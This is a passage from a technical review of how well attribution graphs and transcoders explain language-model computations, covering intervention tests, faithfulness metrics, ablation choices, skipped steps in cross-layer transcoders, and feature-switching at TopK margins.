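Next, they built a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found features for California where the first graph had features for Texas. They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

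This result is good evidence that Claude's answer depends on an internal representation of the state. The prompt still said "Dallas", and a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced the capital of California. The test also depended on the original model's behaviour, so it could have failed.

The swap doesn't show how much of the original answer came from the two-step route. The shortcut may have contributed a great deal, since a strong enough injection could override it even then. The swap alone also doesn't establish that Claude combined "California" with "capital", because the California features might promote "Sacramento" by themselves. The completions that weren't capitals suggest that the "capital" route matters too, but a stricter test would inject California while suppressing "say a capital", and check whether Claude then named something else in California.

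Swaps with some places that are not US states worked only with larger injections. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into the mechanism for this prompt. That is plausible, but a successful swap is weak evidence unless the researcher reports the injection strength it needed. For US states, the result seems to hold more widely, since Birardi and Paulo's similar swaps in Gemma 2 2B worked for most states.

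### How well graphs predict effects in general

Case studies test mechanisms that someone found interesting. To check graphs more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues took 20 prompts and removed every feature in each graph, one at a time. A feature's influence on the logit, which includes indirect paths, predicted how much removing the feature changed the model's output probabilities better than its direct edge to the logit did. Both were better predictors than the feature's activation.

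Another test compared each feature's influence on later features in the graph with how much those features changed when that feature was removed from the model. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, averaged 0.72. A value of 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly by size. Few pairs of features had a large influence but no effect, or the reverse.

The result is encouraging but limited. A rank correlation doesn't show whether the predicted effects are the right size, and this one also left out their sign. The constrained range covered the source feature's layer and the next two, so some of the pairs were direct links, for which the predicted and measured effects were bound to agree. The correlation for distant effects alone is probably lower.

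A harder test compares the local replacement model with the original as a whole. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change at one token position in both models, then compared how the two residual streams had shifted at each later layer. One layer on, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These numbers fit together if the replacement's shift has the right length but points about 37 degrees away from the true one, since two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 have a squared difference of

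$$1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4.$$

The match gets much worse over the following layers. The direction of the shift becomes less accurate gradually, but its size can end up far off, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the local replacement model's fixed normalisation causes the errors in size. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar directions, and in the largest ones the errors in size grew slightly faster.

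As Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, these results seem at odds with the success of their case studies. This is probably largely because the case studies test the graphs less strictly. In them, the researchers change whole groups of features, check whether others rise or fall, and use the layer range with the largest effect. A graph can pass such a test even if its detailed predictions are poor. In principle, a graph predicts how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature. Ameisen and colleagues found these predictions reasonably good over a few layers but much worse over many, and concluded that their circuits may be accurate only at a very coarse level.

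### Tests in other models and with other scores

In June 2026, *DifFRACT* reported a similar experiment on FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that generates images from text in four denoising steps. The experiment covered 86 graphs, each explaining one feature on the image or text side of the model. For each graph, the researchers removed the 30 most influential features from the original model one at a time and measured the change in the other 29. They didn't hold later layers or attention patterns fixed, so this was in some ways a stricter test than the one on the language model.

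| Target of the graph | Graphs | Mean Spearman | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image feature | 51 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Text feature | 35 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

The averages are close to 0.72, which suggests that the language-model result was not a fluke, but the range shows that a good average doesn't guarantee that any particular graph is accurate. Pearson correlations, which depend more on the few largest effects, were higher, at 0.77 and 0.74. The graphs therefore identified the strongest links well but often misranked weaker ones. The 86 graphs came from the paper's case studies, so they are not a random sample, although nobody hand-picked the pairs within each graph.

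Other ways of scoring features can do much worse. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs by averaging how much each input adds to different combinations of the others. They trained probes on sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 small to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to a probe's prediction. Then they changed the features in GPT-2 and measured how much more likely "wonderful" was than "awful" as the next word.

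Across 116 features, the SHAP scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects, depending on the probe. They had no reliable correlation with the direction. Yet SHAP and two gradient-based methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that any of them is right. (The comparison is somewhat hard on SHAP, because it was explaining the probe, while the interventions measured GPT-2's own predictions. Some mismatch would be likely even if SHAP explained the probe perfectly.)

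Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a clause that expressed sentiment, the SHAP scores distinguished the features that had changed from the others with an AUROC of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the one word that expressed sentiment, the AUROC was 0.520, even though GPT-2's preference still moved in the right direction for 77% of the deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion causes small changes in many features, each too small to detect. If so, finding that no single ablation has an effect doesn't show that the features are irrelevant.

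### Choices that make a test easier to pass

An experimenter decides which features to group, which layers to patch and how strongly to intervene. Each choice can be reasonable, but together they give the experimenter many ways to get the expected result.

A successful test of a supernode supports only the claim about the group as a whole. It doesn't show that every feature in the group does what the label suggests, or that the edges between individual features are correct. Fixing the groups in advance, as Lindsey and colleagues did, at least prevents the results from influencing how features are grouped.

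The choice of layers is more worrying because, for each supernode in the acronym study, Ameisen and colleagues used the range that suppressed the logit most. Trying many ranges and reporting the best overestimates the typical effect, and may turn up an effect by chance even where the mechanism is wrong. Reporting the effect for every range would largely solve this and show whether the effect fades at the layers where it should according to the graph.

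Setting a feature to zero often changes the output too little to be useful, so researchers multiply it by a negative number instead. In the acronym example, reversing the only feature in the "say _A" group had a minor effect, and a clear effect required a factor of −5. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they have to overcompensate because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. They may be right, but negative values may also push the model into a state it never enters by itself. *DifFRACT* used factors as extreme as −80.

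Researchers can also change the criterion for success after seeing the result. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. This seems to fit, because 9 plus 9 ends in 8, but by the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2, and the answer was 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns.

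Controls make these choices less of a concern. In one poem, Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" on the line break before the line that ends with that word. They suppressed these features and injected one for "green" at each token in turn. Only the change at the line break affected the final word, so a strong intervention was not enough by itself to change it.

*DifFRACT* used a similar control on images with reflections. Suppressing the feature that its graph ranked as the reflections' main source removed or weakened them in many images. Suppressing two much lower-ranked features from the same layer, at the same strength, changed none of the 85 images.

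A graph should also select features better than methods that take less compute. FLUX tends to draw some objects in their usual colour, even when the prompt asks for a different one, as in "a white stop sign". *DifFRACT* tried to correct this by suppressing a feature for red areas of the image together with three features from the text side, chosen by different methods. An annotator labelled the results for eight prompts, with 30 images each, without knowing which method had been used.

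| How the three extra features were chosen | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph produced the right colour more often than co-activation did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its advantage was that it destroyed the object less often. Without the comparison to co-activation, the rise from 36.2% to 82.1% would have made the graph look much more valuable than it was.

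### Scores that change with the ablation

Removing a component means replacing its output with another value, and the choice of value affects the result. Suppose a component contributes 5 to the logit on one prompt and 4 on average over similar prompts. Setting it to zero lowers the logit by 5, but setting it to its average lowers the logit by only 1. Both figures are correct, but the first includes everything the component does for prompts of this kind, while the second includes only what is particular to this prompt.

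Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that seemingly minor changes in the ablation method greatly altered the faithfulness scores of older circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers. Faithfulness here has the older sense of how well a circuit performs alone. Under a more precise test, two well-known circuits were much less faithful than reported, according to a post on the work, also titled *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*. The post argues that a set of prompts has no single correct circuit, because the type of ablation determines what the circuit has to do.

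One response has been to look for a better ablation. In *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) replace a component with the constant value that harms the model's performance least. They report that searching for circuits with this method finds smaller circuits that perform better. This value is less arbitrary than zero or an average, but using it still addresses only one of several questions researchers could ask by ablating a component.

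Later work found sources of instability other than the ablation method. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that estimates of a component's causal importance varied a good deal even between inputs of the same kind, and that faster approximations varied more. Circuits built from these estimates changed when the researchers resampled the data, paraphrased the prompts or chose different contrasting prompts.

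Feature graphs avoid some of these problems because a sparse feature is inactive on most tokens, so setting it to zero is usually a milder change than setting an attention head to zero. This advantage is lost when researchers set the feature to a large negative value instead. A report of an ablation result therefore needs to include the replacement value, the layers and the prompts.

### How many tests are enough

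Intervention studies often report an average without saying how uncertain it is. *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, published in July 2026, provides ways to calculate the uncertainty for any score between 0 and 1. The simplest applies if the experimenter fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true average lies within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

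of the measured one. With 20 tests and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 0.30. If a graph's predictions scored 0.9 on average over 20 randomly chosen prompts, the true average could be as low as 0.6. Narrowing the margin to 0.05 would take 738 tests.

This formula is conservative, and it fails if the experimenter keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. The paper therefore recommends intervals that remain valid however often the experimenter checks, and that narrow faster when the scores vary little. It applied them to a circuit of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small that identifies who receives something in a sentence. The test copied the heads' normal activations into a run on a corrupted prompt and measured how much of the normal behaviour returned. Establishing an average recovery of at least 0.90 took 102 runs, and at least 0.95 took 357. A more conservative method needed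 1,875 runs for the lower threshold.

Experimenters can also correct for choosing the best of several results. If they try ten layer ranges and want an overall error rate of 5%, the simplest option is to test each range at the 0.5% level. Studies that report only the range with the largest effect would need a correction like this.

The guarantee applies only to the chosen kind of intervention. For one simplified version of a digit-recognition network, agreement with the original fell from 99% to 69% when the probability of swapping each internal value rose from 0.1 to 0.5. A high score also doesn't identify the mechanism, and more runs only make the score more precise. In GPT-2, a circuit of only three heads had an average recovery of 0.964, almost the same as the 13-head circuit's 0.972.

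### Parts that the original may not have

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld set out a more basic objection that underlies all these tests. Since different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, the readable parts of a transcoder might correspond to nothing in the original model. If so, "Texas" in the Dallas case would be a step only in the substitute, and the graph would clearly describe a computation that Claude never performs.

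Šekrst and Geld also reply that the effects come from the original model, since Claude itself answered "Sacramento". A transcoder that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that did not appear. The manipulated features are still the transcoder's, so Šekrst and Geld conclude that intervention reduces the problem without removing it, but they treat the Dallas test as the best standard available.

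The objection matters more for some claims than for others. An intervention adds a vector to Claude's MLP outputs, and Claude's response to that vector is a fact about Claude, regardless of the transcoder. The swap therefore supports the claim that Claude treats certain directions as information about which state to use. It is weaker evidence that Claude has a single unit for Texas or goes through exactly the steps in the graph.

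Suppose the model builds up its representation of Texas over three layers, each depending on the one before, while a single CLT feature writes the result to all three. Constrained patching changes all three outputs at once, so the rest of the model receives a consistent signal and the swap succeeds. The graph would pass the test even though it shows the model's three steps as one.

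## Checking for steps that the graph skips

Interventions can miss a skipped step, and the way researchers train transcoders makes steps easy to skip. Using two small networks whose mechanisms they knew exactly, researchers have shown how a transcoder can match every output of a network but compute it differently. In one case, the transcoder used a memorized answer where the network calculated it. In the other, a cross-layer transcoder did in one step what the network did in two.

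### An answer the model never memorised

Olah's toy model, mentioned earlier, outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs. It uses two neurons per input:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

If $x_i$ is −0.6, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.6. A transcoder that Olah trained on random inputs learned features that almost exactly matched these neurons.

Once the training data repeated one input, $\mathbf{p}$ (three 1s followed by 0s), it also learned the memorised answer described earlier. The feature responsible contributes

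$$\mathbf{p}\,\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x} - b),$$

where $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned numbers. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and $b$ is 2. On $\mathbf{p}$ the dot product is 3, so the feature's activation is 1 and it outputs $\mathbf{p}$, which is the right answer. The features for the three separate inputs had shifted so that they were inactive on $\mathbf{p}$.

Memorisation required both repetition and pressure towards sparsity, and Olah found that its extent depended on the product of the two. Real training text also contains repeated passages, such as software licences, but a language model may memorise those itself, so a feature for a memorised answer is a mistake only if the model has not memorised that answer too.

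The feature's output on $\mathbf{p}$ is correct, but a small change to the input reveals the mistake. If the first value rises from 1 to 1.1, the model's first three outputs become 1.1, 1 and 1. In the transcoder, the dot product rises to 3.1 and the activation to 1.1, so all three outputs become 1.1.

The Jacobian matrix records these sensitivities, with a row for each output and a column for each input. For the first three values at $\mathbf{p}$, the two Jacobians are

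$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{Transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between them to the training loss:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{Transcoder}}\|_F^2.$$

Six entries differ by 1 here, so the penalty is 6. Computing it in full would be far too expensive for a language model. In Gemma 3 4B, whose residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, the Jacobian of one layer has about 6.6 million entries for every token. Olah therefore uses an equivalent average over random vectors $\mathbf{v}$:

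$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{v}}\; K\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}\mathbf{v} - J_{\text{Transcoder}}\mathbf{v}\|_2^2,$$

where the constant $K$ corrects for the length of $\mathbf{v}$. Each sample compares how the two outputs respond to a small push in one random direction, which is cheap to calculate.

With this penalty, the memorised feature disappeared, although the features for the three inputs stayed slightly distorted. Olah presents the result as preliminary, and success in one toy model doesn't show that the method would work in a language model.

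Training might also lower the penalty without correcting the mechanism. A feature with large weights and a very high threshold can be barely active, adding little to the sparsity penalty but a lot to the Jacobian. Olah notes that the tanh penalty makes this workaround harder.

A perfect match may not be desirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other things, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong direction for the feature and nine weak ones for the rest. A good transcoder would leave out the weak ones. It also couldn't match them all, because the rank of its Jacobian (the number of independent directions it covers) can't exceed the number of active features. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues point out this limit in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*. They also compared Jacobians in Anthropic's 18-layer model and found that the match appeared to get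 worse as transcoders grew.

In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the MLP's Jacobian and a transcoder's. This score is hard to judge because even an ideal transcoder would score below 1, by an unknown amount. Features that closely matched a single neuron accounted for nearly all of the similarity, and the other features reached only about 0.05 by themselves. Those other features may help reproduce the layer's outputs without responding to changes in its input as the layer does.

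### Two steps turned into one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies a small network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The result is true when exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The researchers set the network's weights by hand, so they knew every step of its computation.

The first layer has four neurons:

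$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \qquad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1),$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \qquad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1).$$

The second layer has one, which combines their results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1).$$

Suppose a and d are true and b and c are false.

| Neuron | Sum before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $e$ | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| $f$ | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | 0 |
| $g$ | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | 0 |
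| $h$ | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| $i$ | 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |

The network first finds that a and b differ and that c and d differ, and then combines the two findings.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. It used only eight first-layer features, which work as a lookup table. Four correspond to the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and the other four detect that one of the XORs is false.

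On the input in the table, only one feature is active. Its decoder for the first layer writes the values of $e$ and $h$, and its decoder for the second layer writes the value of $i$. On inputs where the expression is false, two or three features are active and their contributions to $i$ cancel.

A graph built from this CLT would show the inputs activating one feature, which produces the answer directly. It would have no path from $e$ and $h$ to $i$, although $i$ depends entirely on them. If someone sets $e$ and $h$ to 0 in the second layer's input, the network's sum becomes 0 − 1 and $i$ falls to 0. The CLT would still output 1, because its first-layer feature writes that value directly. When the researchers cut the connection between the two layers, the network could no longer compute the expression.

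They also trained per-layer transcoders on the same network. These reconstructed the outputs just as well but kept both steps. The second-layer encoder had weights only for $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and its features were active only when the expression was true. A per-layer transcoder can't take the CLT's shortcut because its first-layer features can't write to the second layer's output.

Comparing Jacobians would also catch this mistake. On the input in the table, raising $e$ by 0.1 raises $i$ by 0.1 in the network, but the CLT has no active second-layer feature that could respond.

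Someone might reply that a CLT that is right on all 16 inputs has explained everything there is to explain. One reader of the work asked for a test on values other than 1 and −1, where the two might disagree, but the researchers tested the CLT only on the 16 inputs. A one-step network built by hand shows how a disagreement could arise. It has one neuron for each true case, such as

$$\text{ReLU}(a - b - c + d - 3),$$

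and adds up their outputs. It agrees with the original on all 16 inputs. But if $a$ is 2, $b$ is −1, and $c$ and $d$ are 0, then $e$ is 2 and the original outputs 1, while the one-step network outputs 0. The trained CLT may behave differently from this network, but the example shows that skipping a step can lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

### Why training favours the shortcut

The incentive comes from the sparsity penalty, which treats all of a feature's decoder vectors as one long vector. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and one decoder vector of length 1. With the constant $c$ set to 1, its penalty is tanh(1), or 0.76. If the feature gains a second decoder vector of the same length for a later layer, the joint length rises only to $\sqrt{2}$ and the penalty to 0.89. Writing to another layer therefore adds 0.13 to the penalty, while a new feature in that layer would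 add 0.76.

The gap in penalty grows as features become more active. At an activation of 4, the extra decoder adds less than 0.001 to the penalty, while the new feature adds about 1. Some CLTs keep a fixed number of the strongest features instead of using this penalty, so they don't penalize extra decoders.

The shortcut may need many more features. Ameisen and colleagues explain why in their study of addition. A feature is active when the sum of its inputs passes a threshold, so a feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No single feature can therefore detect all the sums of 5, and only the sums of 5, directly from the two numbers. For the same reason, no single feature can compute XOR, and the toy CLT needed a separate feature for each true case.

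With two XORs, only four cases are true. A network that combined ten XORs in the same way would need 21 neurons, but a lookup table would need 1,024 features for the true cases alone. The toy model is thus unusually favourable to the shortcut, as its designers acknowledge. In a language model, a CLT is more likely to skip steps in computations with few common variants, such as completing a passage repeated word for word in many documents.

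Changes to training might reduce the problem. One option is to penalise each decoder vector separately, so that writing to two layers is penalised about as much as using two features. The researchers considered this the most promising fix but hadn't tried it. In the online comments, a reader who had tried something similar on Qwen3 reported little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

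Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In a model with 80 layers, a limit of five layers per feature would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, and training would take much less compute. Features could still skip steps within their five layers.

### Shorter chains in language models

Nobody knows the true mechanism of a language model in the same detail, so the evidence there is indirect. Part of it comes from the length of the paths in the graphs. In the toy graph from the section on building graphs, the token reaches the logit by a two-step path with a strength of 0.15 and a three-step path with a strength of 0.42. Weighted by strength, the average length is

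$$\frac{0.15 \times 2 + 0.42 \times 3}{0.57} \approx 2.7.$$

The averages given earlier, 2.3 steps for a CLT and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders, come from the capital-city analogy prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Ameisen and colleagues found that the per-layer graph for this prompt contained a path through seven features that all represented Copenhagen. In the CLT graph, features in layer 1 replaced these seven.

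Shorter paths may be an improvement. Several layers can act like one large MLP, each adding to the same feature without depending on the others. In that case, using seven nodes for one concept makes the graph longer but not more informative. And if the transcoders lack one of the seven features, nobody can trace the path past the gap.

This explanation doesn't cover another part of the same per-layer graph, where the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced one another over several layers. The CLT graph leaves out this whole exchange, which is more than repetition because Denmark and Copenhagen are different concepts. Ameisen and colleagues say that the CLT is unfaithful here to the extent that the exchange also happens in the original model.

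Counting the active features in each layer gives more evidence. If early features replace later ones, a CLT should have many active features in early layers and few in late ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this pattern in GPT-2 small, where the CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers. In the same paper, per-layer transcoders trained jointly on all layers had similar numbers of active features in every layer, so the imbalance seems to come from the cross-layer design and not from the model's activations.

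Not all larger models have this peak at the start. Zhuo and colleagues let a CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base distribute 360 active features per token over 36 layers, an average of 10 per layer. The number peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, where the MLP outputs were among the hardest to reconstruct. Layer 3 received 13.8, far more than the difficulty of reconstructing its outputs would suggest, and the last layer received 0.9. In other CLTs, the number generally rose with depth before dropping sharply in the last few layers, according to a technical appendix to *The Circuits Research Landscape*.

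In all of these results, few features are active in the last layers. In Qwen3, with 10 active features in every layer, about 25% of the variance in most of the last layers remained unexplained, so those layers were not especially easy to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that features from earlier layers partly reconstruct the late outputs. A CLT is supposed to work this way, but as a result its graph contains few nodes where a late step could appear.

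The effect on graphs looks dramatic in Gemma 2 2B. The researchers behind the Boolean model added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token, layer by layer. With per-layer transcoders, the running total grew steadily through the model. With a CLT, nearly all of it came from features in layers 0 and 1. (Their text gives the number of prompts as 60, but the caption to their chart gives 45 without explaining the difference.)

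Some of this contrast comes from how the graph assigns features to layers. It places a CLT feature in the layer where the feature reads, even if the feature writes mostly to much later layers. A feature that reads in layer 1 and writes to layer 20 counts as an early contribution, although the original model may do that computation in layer 20. Different groups also trained the two kinds of transcoder with different methods, so the design may not explain the whole difference.

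### Two explanations of one licence

The clearest disagreement concerns the MIT software licence, which contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. The researchers wanted to know whether the model recalls the text as a whole or also uses general knowledge of grammar.

The graph built with per-layer transcoders has two groups of late features. One promotes any form of the word "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes another present-tense verb. Together they single out "sell". The graph suggests that the model uses general grammar and adds a small correction for the memorised text.

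The CLT graph also has a feature for "sell", but it connects mostly to features in the first two layers, which respond to particular tokens or are active on almost everything. The researchers found no counterpart to the group for present-tense verbs. This graph suggests that the model simply looks up the next word.

The test of whether the verb features were specific to the licence used 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts, all generated by a language model. The features were active in the expected places on 11 of the verb-list prompts and none of the controls. Multiplying the features by −0.7 made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". On an invented licence, the same change shifted the predictions towards words like "publishing" and "printing".

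These results show that the features represent something more general than the MIT licence, so treating them as part of a memorised passage would be misleading. The results are weaker evidence that the per-layer graph shows the right mechanism. The two features the researchers changed are in layers 22 and 25, and layer 25 is the model's last. Features this late can change the prediction by promoting or suppressing tokens almost directly, even if the earlier part of the graph is wrong. The researchers accept that the CLT's account of the licence could be correct and that the intermediate structure may be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

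Another reader objected that the case shows only that one CLT missed one feature. Any dictionary lacks some features, so a single gap isn't evidence of a systematic bias. The researchers replied that the sparsity penalty gives a reason to expect more such gaps, and said they were looking for further cases. To establish a pattern, someone would need to take many intermediate features that matter in the original model and count how often CLTs lack them.

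Shabalin and Piotrowski made a broader but less direct comparison using CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They measured how much of each feature's decoder weight goes to later layers. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less its encoder resembled any single neuron's, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They suggest that the cross-layer connections are not faithful to the model. But a feature that correctly combined the work of neurons in several layers would also not closely resemble any one of them, so the correlation fits both explanations.

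### Comparing both graphs and cutting the middle step

A practical way to find skipped steps is to compare two graphs of the same prompt, one from a CLT and one from per-layer transcoders. A skipped step may show up as a concept that lies between the input and the output in the per-layer graph but is missing from the CLT graph, as Denmark is in the Copenhagen example. Comparing the number of active features in each layer also helps. A layer with active neurons but no active CLT features, like the second layer of the Boolean network, is a strong warning that the graph skips a step.

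If the two graphs disagree, comparing them doesn't show which is right. They could also share a mistake even when they agree. Olah's memorised feature arose in an ordinary single-layer transcoder, so both designs could learn it. The next step is therefore an experiment on the original model.

The experimenter removes the suspected middle feature's contribution from the MLP output at its own layer and measures the target logit in two runs. The first run holds the later MLP layers at their original outputs, so the logit changes only by what the feature contributed to it directly. The second run recomputes those layers, so any further change in the logit must come from layers that used the feature. In the Boolean network, $i$ stays at 1 in the first run and falls to 0 in the second.

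The intervention should cover only one layer, because constrained patching over a longer range would hold fixed the later layers whose response the experiment is meant to measure.

A difference between the runs with and without the feature shows that later layers depend on it, but they may only be amplifying it rather than using it to compute something new. The experimenter therefore also has to check what those layers stop writing to the residual stream when the feature is removed.

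| Change in the logit when later layers respond | What later layers stop writing | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About the same as when they are fixed | Little or nothing | The layers contribute separately, and one CLT feature can fairly stand for them |
| Larger | More of the same feature | Amplification, which the CLT graph shortens without losing a concept |
| Larger | A different feature | A separate step, which the CLT graph skips |

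Making the same removal in the CLT's local replacement model shows the effect that the CLT graph predicts. If the logit in the original model falls much further than predicted because later layers stop writing a different feature, the per-layer graph describes that step better. A small fall is harder to interpret, since the model may have another way to produce the same answer.

The test is least useful near the end of the model, where few layers are left to respond. In the licence example, removing the earlier features that activate the verb features in the per-layer graph would be more informative. If the verb features then became inactive and the model began to predict "selling", that would support the per-layer account. If the prediction stayed the same, the CLT's simpler account would become more plausible.

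## Checking what happens when the set of active features changes

An attribution graph contains only the features that were active on its prompt. Its predictions assume that those features stay active and that all others stay inactive. The toy graph from the section on building graphs shows how this can fail. Removing feature A reduces feature B's input from 1.5 to 0.3, and the prediction that the logit would fall by 2.28 assumed that B would stay weakly active. But if B needs an input of at least 0.5 to be active, it switches off. The logit then loses all of B's contribution as well as the direct contribution from A:

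$$0.6 + 2.1 = 2.70.$$

The logit ends up at 0.3 instead of 0.72. The arrows don't show this, because a weight gives the contribution per unit of activation and not the receiving feature's threshold.

### How close features are to switching

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) uses the term "margin" for how far a feature's input can fall before the feature switches off. B's margin is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. Removing A lowers B's input by 1.2, so B switches off.

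Li studied sparse autoencoders, mostly of the TopK type, which have no fixed threshold. A TopK autoencoder gives every feature a score, keeps the $k$ highest positive scores as activations, and sets all other activations to zero. Whether a feature is active therefore depends on the other features' scores too. If $p_j$ is the score of feature $j$, and $\theta_k$ and $\theta_{k+1}$ are the $k$th highest score and the next one down, the margin is

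$$\mu_j = \begin{cases} p_j - \max(\theta_{k+1}, 0) & \text{if } j \text{ is active,} \\ p_j - \max(\theta_k, 0) & \text{if } j \text{ is inactive.} \end{cases}$$

Li measured how often features switch by taking pairs of autoencoders from consecutive layers of small Pythia models, changing one active feature in the earlier layer, and recomputing the features in the later one. On five public TopK pairs, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the later layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing a feature by a tenth did so in 19% to 25% of cases.

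Li compared two ways of predicting the new activations. Both use the gradient to estimate the change $\delta_j$ in the score of every feature $j$. The standard prediction, which corresponds to reading an attribution graph, applies these changes only to the features that were already active. The alternative applies them to all features and then selects the top $k$ again:

$$a_j^{\text{standard}} = \begin{cases} p_j + \delta_j & \text{if } j \text{ was active,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad a^{\text{again}} = \text{TopK}(p_1 + \delta_1,\; p_2 + \delta_2,\; \ldots).$$

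Here $a$ stands for the predicted activations. An invented example with $k = 2$ shows the difference:

| Feature | Score before | Predicted change | Score after | Standard prediction | Selecting again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.52 | −0.03 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | +0.02 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |

Feature 3's score rises by only 0.02, but this moves it past feature 2, and its activation jumps from 0 to 0.52. In the real results, when the set of active features changed, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations on average.

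Li scored each prediction by the size of its error relative to the size of the true change, so 0 is a perfect score and 1 is the score for predicting no change. These are the median errors after setting one feature to zero:

| Autoencoder pair | Standard prediction | Selecting again |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4, TopK | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7, TopK | 0.774 | 0.032 |
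| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4, TopK | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4, ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The last two rows cover the same layers of the same model, and the standard prediction is about ten times as accurate with ReLU features. ReLU features also switched often, in 69% of cases, but a ReLU activation rises gradually from zero, so a feature that has only just switched on contributes very little. (The two releases also differ in how their makers trained them, so the selection rule may not explain the whole gap.)

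The transcoders behind the Claude graphs use JumpReLU, which has fixed thresholds. Li defines the margin for JumpReLU features as the score minus the threshold, but didn't measure any JumpReLU dictionaries. The TopK figures probably don't carry over to them. A JumpReLU activation also jumps when its feature switches on, but JumpReLU features don't compete for a fixed number of places, and this competition explains much of the TopK result. On the first pair, the median error, averaged over interventions of three strengths, was 0.564 for the standard prediction, 0.516 when Li applied the predicted changes to every feature but kept the old cutoff, and 0.033 when the cutoff could move. The TopK results are more relevant to cross-layer transcoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest features, such as three of the four that Zhuo and colleagues trained.

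Selecting again helps less when someone removes many features together, as in tests of large supernodes. When all 16 active features were removed from the first pair's earlier layer, selecting again gave an error of 0.670, slightly worse than the standard prediction's 0.631. Averaging the gradient over five points along the way and then selecting again reduced the error to 0.124.

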